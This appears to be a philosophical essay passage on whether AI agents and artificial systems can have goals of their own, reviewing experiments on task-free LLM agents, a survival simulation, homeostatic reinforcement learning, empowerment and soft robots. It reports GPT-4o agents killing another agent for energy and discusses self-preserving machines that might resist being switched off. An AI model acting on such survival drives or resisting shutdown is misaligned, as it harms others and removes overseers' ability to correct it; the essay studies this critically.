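These experiments all gave the models a choice to make. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, instead gave agents no task. They had a memory they could write to and a way to message a human operator, who mostly answered questions. Each time an agent finished a response, the software started it again with its previous thoughts and a private note it had written to itself. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run.

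In seven of the eighteen runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, first reviewed from memory how ants find routes. It then proposed a "negative" scent that would warn other ants away, worked out the mathematics, and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so in the last cycle it went through the code step by step and found four mistakes. In four other runs, the agent experimented on itself. One, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted what it would do first in its next cycle, got it wrong, and redesigned the experiment. In the remaining seven, the agents mostly philosophised about their own nature.

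The models were fairly consistent in the activity they chose. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Only Grok 4 did something different each time. The o3 agent kept to its project for ten cycles and corrected its own work, so by a reasonable standard it was pursuing an aim that nobody had specified.

"No task" is not quite accurate, because the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and left it to choose only what to explore. The software also restarted the agent every time, so it never had to begin on its own initiative. In the Gemini run, the operator's replies helped the agent define its purpose. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for all these patterns and does not claim that the agents are self-aware.

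Wang and colleagues later ran a larger test of the same kind, with twenty sessions for each of twenty models. The researchers told the models they had free time and gave them a command line and web access for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, and some weaker models got confused by the tools and stopped early. More capable models did more and covered more topics. When the models could only write, they were much more alike, and a language model that sorted the results labelled 336 of 400 essays "contemplative". This gives some support to the middle view, that a system needs an environment to have goals, because the models' activities differed mainly when they had something to act on. However, the models still had tendencies without tools, and these were similar across models.

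While doing assigned work, agents can also pursue aims that nobody gave them, as METR reported in August 2026 about agents in an OpenAI evaluation. Such an aim may still depend on the original task. Fourie discusses instrumental goals, which nobody programmed but which help a system reach a programmed goal. The website agent would have one if it started looking for extra storage to keep better logs. That takes more initiative than following a list of steps, but the agent would still be seeking storage because of the operator's request.

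### When energy runs out

Enactivists would most like to see a system try to stay alive, since they trace other goals back to that aim. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a simulated world where each step used energy and agents died when they ran out. The agents could move, collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but did not tell them to survive.

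In the harshest version, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from the north. GPT-4o always went when the way was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through deadly poison.

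These numbers are less reliable than they look. All the reported rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests there may have been only six trials of each kind. The poison test is also ambiguous. Models that entered the poison got fewer than seven steps north on average, compared with up to fourteen on the safe route, presumably because they died on the way. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure might also have stayed put, because a dead agent can't collect it.

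When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. (With six trials per prompt, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.) They suggest that GPT-4o had been acting on a real survival instinct, since it attacked less often when the danger was only part of a game. A person would behave in much the same way, because losing at a game doesn't kill her. But GPT-4o was in a simulation with either prompt, and the added sentence didn't change what would happen to it. The sentence did make the prompt less like a story about starvation, in which people sometimes kill for food, and more like a story about a game, in which they usually don't need to.

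If the agents had a general drive to survive, we would expect to see it in other dangerous situations too. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials with two agents, whether or not the prompt mentioned a game, but it always walked into the poison when told to fetch the treasure. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy that it needed, yet usually refused to enter the poison. The drive predicts very little if we have to explain each exception separately, by saying that an instruction outweighed it in Gemini and kindness outweighed it in Haiku.

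Szeider's runs are a useful comparison because his agents really were about to stop. None of the eighteen, including three that ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to continue beyond its session or asked for more abilities. The prompt did not mention that the run would end after ten cycles, and the agents had few ways to prolong it, so this is not strong evidence that they were indifferent to stopping. But it fits the idea that language models imitate survival behavior when a text describes hunger and death, rather than trying to keep themselves running.

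Masumori and Ikegami also attribute the behaviour to human writing, which they think is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. Coming from training does not by itself show that the agents lack a drive. A stronger reason to doubt that they have one is that their behaviour depends so much on how the scene is described, whereas a hungry dog keeps looking for food however anyone describes its situation.

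### What behaviour can and cannot refute

A functionalist can accept all of these experiments as relevant but should attribute only some of the desires they suggest. The tendency to avoid tedious work appears in many models, affects what they do and helps to predict it, so on Stalnaker's definition it is a reasonable candidate for a weak desire. The ranking of human lives by nationality is a poor candidate because, although it predicts what a model will say when offered a choice, the model works no harder for the lives it ranks highest. Dennett's test leads to a similar conclusion, since if we treated the model as wanting to save those lives, we would expect better essays than it writes.

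Enactivists can grant that the o3 agent pursued its ant project with some determination, but they will say it did so without concern for the outcome. If the project had failed, no process in the agent would have run down, and the software would have started the next cycle as usual. The objection seems to apply to the simulated world too, even though failure there leads to death, because "energy" is a number that the software keeps. When it reaches zero, the program stops calling the model, which continues unchanged elsewhere.

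For a Heideggerian, the most striking case might be a run with Claude Opus 4.1. The agent asked how one could win its exchange with the operator, who replied that he was mortal, so the exchange could not go on for ever. The agent concluded that "Scarcity creates significance", which is close to Heidegger's view of why death matters. But the mortality was the operator's. A Heideggerian would call the agent's remark idle talk, and the agent did not give anything up or change its plans in a way that would show otherwise.

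Followers of Damasio would want to know whether the agents felt anything, but asking them doesn't help much. Szeider had all six models rate each run from 1 to 10 for how much experience it showed. The same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it.

The experiments count against some claims that critics of machine goals have made or might make. They show that a system without a living or sensorimotor body can keep to an aim over many steps, recover from a setback and correct its own mistakes. Such a system can probably also do more than the particular thing it was told to do, although the evidence for this is thinner because every prompt gave the agents some encouragement. The experiments don't rule out the claim that such systems never start anything without outside prompting, since the researchers' software always started them.

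Better scores on these tests would not refute the enactivist claim that nothing matters to these systems in the thick sense. Even if a model held the same preferences under every wording, worked hard for the outcomes it ranked highest and chose its own projects for years, enactivists could still ask what it would lose by failing. For the same reason, they can't cite the models' inconsistency or weak effort as evidence for their view.

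## Can needs be built into a machine?

If present systems have nothing to lose, an engineer could try to build one that has something to lose. Researchers have tried this with simulated animals and proposed it for robots. Their work also bears on how a need leads to action. A creature may need sugar without doing anything to get it, so a theory of motivation has to explain this link, which enactivism left open.

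### Hunger as a distance from a set point

Older theories of homeostasis held that an animal corrects a deviation when it detects one, but "go and eat" is not much of a plan when the food is hidden or runs away. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal could learn a complicated plan from rewards, but not why anything is rewarding in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, joined the two by defining reward in terms of needs. An animal's drive is the distance of its internal variables, such as blood sugar and temperature, from their set points, and reward is the fall in drive. With a single variable $h$, a set point $h^*$ and squared distance, this gives

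$$D(h) = (h^* - h)^2, \qquad r = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal adds 20. For an agent at 60, the meal reduces the drive from 1,600 to 400, so the reward is 1,200. An agent at 90 goes up to 110, which is equally far from the set point, so its reward is 0. An agent already at 100 would get a reward of −400 for eating. The same meal therefore gives a hungrier agent a larger reward, and nobody has to program the agent to stop eating when it is full.

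Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its deviations as small as possible over time, provided that it discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards over a period add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T$$

which depends only on the first and last states. An agent could then come close to starving in between at no cost, as long as it ate before the end.

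This definition also explains how animals can act before they have a deficit. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a signal each day, followed immediately by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm themselves at the signal. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent whose only reward was a fall in drive learned the same response.

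Animals have many needs at once. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews models in which a separate learner handles each need and the learners compete to choose the next action.

### Agents that share food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether agents that regulate their own energy would also help each other. Their simplest simulation resembles an experiment in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't reach any. At each step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. A high-energy agent that gets no food has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

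A Possessor that regulated only its own energy hardly ever shared. It still didn't share when the researchers let it observe the Partner's energy. It learned to share only when they added half of the Partner's drive to its own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

With the values that Yoshida and Man chose, going from low to high energy reduces an agent's drive by about 2.9. A well-fed Possessor that feeds a hungry Partner gains half of this, about 1.5, and takes a 10% risk of losing 2.9 itself, an average loss of about 0.3. Over the next step alone, the Possessor therefore benefits from sharing if the weight on the Partner's drive is above 0.1. Without the added term, it would take the same risk and gain nothing.

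Agents that could also observe the Partner's energy fed the Partner more often when its energy was low. In a larger simulation, both agents moved around a field, and either could not move if its energy fell too low. One agent learned to fetch food for its immobilised partner, which could then move again. Yoshida and Man call a body like this vulnerable because an agent that fails to meet its needs is then less able to meet them.

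### Keeping options open

Homeostatic agents only have the needs that somebody lists for them. Empowerment is an attempt to avoid such a list. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what its sensors will register next:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the action, $S_{t+1}$ is the next sensor state, and $I$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. A robot in an open room that can move north, south, east or west, and tell the results apart, has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of these moves leave it where it is, so it has three distinguishable outcomes and about 1.6 bits. A dead agent has 0 bits, because nothing it could do would change its next sensor state.

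Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that empowerment could be an intrinsic value for enactive AI. It can be calculated for any body from the agent's own sensors and actions, without reference to a task. It also falls to zero when the agent loses the ability to act, so a designer doesn't have to define death or say that it is bad. An energy level is a less reliable sign of this loss, since someone can switch off a robot whose battery is full. An agent with no empowerment can't do anything to recover it, so an agent that maintains its empowerment also maintains its ability to keep doing so. Guckelsberger and Salge compare this circularity to the self-production of living things.

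They also think that empowerment can meet Froese and Ziemke's requirement of adaptivity. On a narrow bridge in a strong wind, an agent near the edge is more likely to be blown off and lose its ability to act. An agent that looks ahead can therefore prefer the middle before anything harms it.

However, Guckelsberger and Salge accept that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious. If nothing threatens the agent, it can keep its options open indefinitely with nothing at stake. A living thing can also lack empowerment for a time. A patient under general anaesthetic, for example, can't influence anything for an hour, but her cells go on maintaining themselves.

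Empowerment also doesn't explain most of what people want. An agent choosing among four doors has 2 bits of empowerment whether they lead to four dinners or four empty rooms. And many goals involve giving up options, as when a carpenter spends her savings on a workshop and ties herself to one town. Guckelsberger and Salge say that agents should keep their options open when they lack more specific goals. That is a sensible policy, but it doesn't explain where specific goals come from.

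Engineers call both empowerment and curiosity rewards "intrinsic motivation" because a system calculates them from its own activity, not from success at a task. A typical curiosity reward is the size of the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next. The two rewards can favour opposite behaviour. If a maze contains a television showing random pictures, an agent rewarded for curiosity may stop and watch it forever, since it can never predict the next picture. The television adds nothing to an agent's empowerment if the agent can't affect what is on it.

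Curiosity rewards encourage an agent to explore, but they don't give it an intrinsic norm in the enactivist sense. The designer decided that prediction errors should count as good, and an agent that stops encountering surprises loses only reward.

### Upside-down vision and soft bodies

In 2000, Di Paolo published a simulation of wheeled robots that regulated the activity of their own artificial neurons. He used simulated evolution to select robots that approached lights and kept this activity within limits. If a neuron's activity went outside its limits, the connections to it changed until it came back. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, a simple version of giving a person spectacles that invert what she sees. The robots first turned away from the lights. This pushed their neurons' activity outside its limits, so the connections changed, and some robots eventually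 approached lights again, although he had never selected them for coping with the swap.

The robots' recovery is impressive because no one had described to them the error they were correcting. But the lights did nothing for the robots. They returned to approaching lights because evolution had selected for stable neurons and approaching lights together. A robot whose neurons stayed within their limits while it drove away from every light would have had nothing to correct.

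In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) revisits these models and asks whether habits could form an identity beyond that of the organism. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain in *The Problem of Meaning* that this approach is appealing because it doesn't require building a robot with a metabolism, which has proved difficult. A robot could instead acquire a self-sustaining web of habits, though Di Paolo's light-seeking robots didn't have one.

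Man and Damasio prefer to start with a vulnerable physical body. In their 2019 article, *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they complain that researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?". They suggest giving a machine its own overarching goal of self-preservation. They favour soft robots because engineers can spread sensors throughout a flexible material, so the robot can register pressure or a tear anywhere in its body. A rigid metal arm is tougher but registers much less of what happens to it.

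According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio want robots to have an "artificial equivalent of feeling". But regulating a body doesn't guarantee this, because a soft robot could regulate itself with no more feeling than a kidney has. Damasio's theory must also explain why some regulation is felt. A robot that pulls away from a sharp edge would not show that it had felt the edge.

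### From staying alive to caring for others

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, want to build agents that care about people. Damasio is one of the group. They borrow two of Heidegger's terms and define them for reinforcement learning:

- An agent has being-in-the-world if its sensors, its motors and the rules by which it chooses actions are all part of the environment, so that events there can change them.
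- It has being-towards-death if it will drift, unless it acts to prevent this, towards states in which no action makes any difference and from which nobody will restart it.

A designer could make a simulated agent's abilities depend on its condition, by blurring its vision as its energy falls or weakening its motors with use. For damage to last, some changes must be much harder to undo than others. Putting the lid back on a glass jar is easy, but repairing a smashed jar takes far more time and energy, and a dead agent can't reverse its death at all.

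Both definitions are useful, but they leave out most of what Heidegger meant. A thermostat that overheats in the room it heats satisfies the first, and the second describes what he called perishing rather than death. Christov-Moore and colleagues say they are using his term only as a mnemonic. That is fair, but it means they can't use his account of care to show that their agents would have it.

They give their own argument instead. A mortal agent must act to stay intact. In an unpredictable world, the best way to do this over a long time is to keep many options open, which means maximising empowerment. Other agents can add to these options or take them away, so the agent benefits from keeping helpful ones in good condition. The boundary of the self is also not fixed. An agent that can predict another and coordinate with it reliably may come to treat it as part of itself, and so maintain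 it too.

Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a framework and report no experiment of their own. The weakest part of the framework is the step from maintaining oneself to caring for others. An agent that keeps others in good condition because it benefits from doing so is like a farmer who looks after a cow until it stops giving milk. Most people would say that a nurse who cares about a patient wants him to recover even if he can never do anything for her.

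The idea of an expanding self could close this gap, because a part of oneself isn't merely useful, but reliability is the wrong test for what belongs to the self. A newborn is hard to predict, can't coordinate with anyone, and leaves her parents with fewer options than before, so she does much worse on this test than their car. Parents presumably care more about the baby because evolution favoured creatures that protected their young, even though doing so often reduces the parent's own chance of survival.

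Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the food-sharing simulations as support. In these simulations, agents helped each other when Yoshida and Man programmed each agent's drive to include its partner's. Agents driven only to maintain themselves didn't share. The lack of sharing is unsurprising in the first simulation, because the Partner could never do anything in return. But in the simulation on the field, each agent could rescue the other, and they still didn't share without the programmed link.

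However, these results don't refute the argument that keeping a partner healthy could benefit an agent in the long term. On the field, each agent had an accident about once every 2,000 steps. The agents discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than a hundredth of an immediate one. This made them too short-sighted to learn that a healthy partner might save them one day. A fairer test would use agents that plan much further ahead and would leave out the link.

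Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite agents that try to maximise the variety of their future actions and states. These agents wander when they have plenty of energy and go straight to food when they don't. In one simulation, such an agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a "pet" could move around more. Its designers had not told it to help. It did so because they had counted the pet's states among those whose variety it was maximising, which made the pet's condition part of the agent's own goal, as in the food-sharing simulations.

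A machine that tries to preserve itself may resist being switched off. Guckelsberger and Salge say that a robot maximising its empowerment would do so. Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that their agents might too, but they argue that a powerful system with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction because they share our priorities. The second argument depends on the agents coming to care about others. Otherwise, survival could be the only priority they share with us.

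### A need, or a number that a designer chose?

Calling a variable "energy" in these simulations does not prove that the agent needs it, since the equations would be the same if the researchers had called it "score". A more informative test is what would happen if the designer moved the set point. Suppose she changed it from 100 to 30 in the first example. If the variable affects nothing except reward, the agent will settle at 30 and be no worse off. A person whose body held its temperature at 30 degrees, however, would soon be in serious danger. A human body therefore needs a temperature near 37 degrees, whereas 100 is only a target for the agent.

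The agents that moved around a field are an intermediate case. They could not move when their energy was below –0.7, so if the designers had lowered the set point from 0 to –0.8, the agents would have stopped for lack of food. Given the rules of the simulation, some energy levels really were better than others for an agent that had to keep moving. The designers also wrote those rules, but that doesn't obviously make them unreal, since people would still need to eat even if a god had designed the laws of chemistry.

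Designers can also choose how much a need matters. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) adds a penalty for internal instability to an agent's other objectives, weighted by a number $\lambda$. It suggests that such an agent might not accept serious damage to itself to complete a task. But if the agent just subtracts the penalty from the task's reward, a large enough reward will still outweigh the damage, and if $\lambda$ is zero, the agent will work until it breaks. A hunger striker can give her hunger no weight in her decisions, but she still needs food.

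### Do free-energy models have values of their own?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle might seem to get rid of the designer's choice. It describes any system that maintains its organisation as keeping itself in states that are probable for that kind of system. A fish is usually in water, so being on a beach is very improbable for a fish. In this theory, the "surprise" of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability,

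$$-\ln p(s)$$

and free energy is a quantity that is never lower than surprise and is easier to calculate. A system that keeps its free energy low therefore tends to stay in its usual states. Keramati and Gutkin point out that one can read drive as surprise in this sense, and Yoshida and Man did so in their first simulation. They assigned a probability of 0.95 to high energy and 0.05 to low energy, so a hungry agent was in a state that was improbable by its own standard.

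But the free energy principle applies to almost everything. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam come to swing in time, and the theory can describe each as inferring the motion of the other. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference and agree that it doesn't make a pendulum an agent. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that choose between courses of action by the free energy they expect from each. Such a system tries both to reach the observations it prefers and to learn more about its surroundings.

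Kiverstein and colleagues' main example is a bacterium simulated by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues. It tumbled while it could still learn something from tumbling, and ran when it expected to find more food. Kiverstein and colleagues think this is a minimal form of agency, and that reducing expected free energy could be an intrinsic norm for an artificial agent.

But Tschantz and colleagues had to specify their simulated bacterium's preferences. If they had given it a preference for acid, the same equations would have moved it towards acid without harming it, whereas a real bacterium with that preference would die. The mathematics can describe how a system acts on its values, but it takes those values as given. Kiverstein and colleagues seem to accept this, since they say the free-energy principle needs enactivism to explain where meaning comes from.

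Researchers also dispute whether the mathematics fits agents at all. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argue that it applies only when a system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically, whereas agency requires the system to take the lead. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the equations are idealisations, which real systems can violate for a while. This answer may save the equations as a description of agents, but it makes it harder to claim that following them gives a system values of its own.

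Kiverstein and colleagues end by raising, but not resolving, the objection that a computer model of an autonomous system might not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence might not be intelligent. The simulated bacterium exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings and doesn't produce itself. Froese, one of the three, and Shigeru Taguchi had argued in 2019 that an organism exists because of what it does, whereas a simulated agent exists because a computer is running it. This is the clearest reason to think that simulated precariousness is not real precariousness.

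Froese and Taguchi also argue that meaning can't affect what an agent does in a fully deterministic simulation, so an artificial agent would need some indeterminacy. This argument is less convincing. A programmer can easily add random numbers to a simulation, but nobody would conclude that food had begun to matter to the simulated agent. And sugar would still be good for bacteria even if their chemistry turned out to be deterministic.

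### A program, a battery and a droplet

In one respect, a robot with a draining battery comes closer to having needs than a simulated agent does, because its motors stop when the voltage drops too low and no change to the program can prevent this. But Vernon and colleagues observe that living things are both delicate, meaning easily damaged, and dissipative, meaning they need a constant supply of energy or matter to stay as they are. A robot is delicate but not dissipative, since it still exists when its battery is flat.

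Some simple chemical systems produce their own parts. In 1992, the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi and his colleagues described microscopic clusters of soap-like molecules that speed up the reaction producing more of those molecules. These clusters depend on a supply of ingredients in a way that no simulated agent does. But when the ingredients run low, the reaction slows down and the clusters do nothing to counter the shortage.

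The five positions therefore give different answers when asked whether each of these could have goals of its own:

| Position | Simulated agent with an energy deficit | Robot with a draining battery | Self-producing droplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | yes, if the deficit guides flexible behaviour | yes, on the same condition | no, it does nothing about a shortage |
| An environment is enough | yes, if its world follows consistent rules | yes | no, it ranks nothing as better or worse |
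| Affective | no, unless it has something like feeling | no, unless it has something like feeling | no |
| Enactivist | no, it only models a need | no, it does not produce or repair itself | no, it has needs but does not act on them |
| Phenomenological | no | no | no |

Functionalists and people who think an environment is enough judge by behaviour whether a system has goals of its own, so the battery makes no difference to them. Followers of Damasio require feeling, and enactivists require that the system produce itself and act to protect that process. Heideggerians require a way of being someone, which they would probably say a real bacterium lacks too.

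None of the artificial systems described here both has a real need and acts on it. The simulated agent acts in response to a deficit that may not be a real need, while the droplet has something like a need but doesn't act on it. A machine that had to find energy and replace its own worn parts might do both, and homeostatic reinforcement learning already provides much of the link between deficit and action.

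Even then, the machine would have a stake only in outcomes that affected its needs. If the website agent had to replace its own failing disks, a broken disk would be bad for it, but a broken checkout would be bad only for the shop, unless the shop's income paid for the disks.
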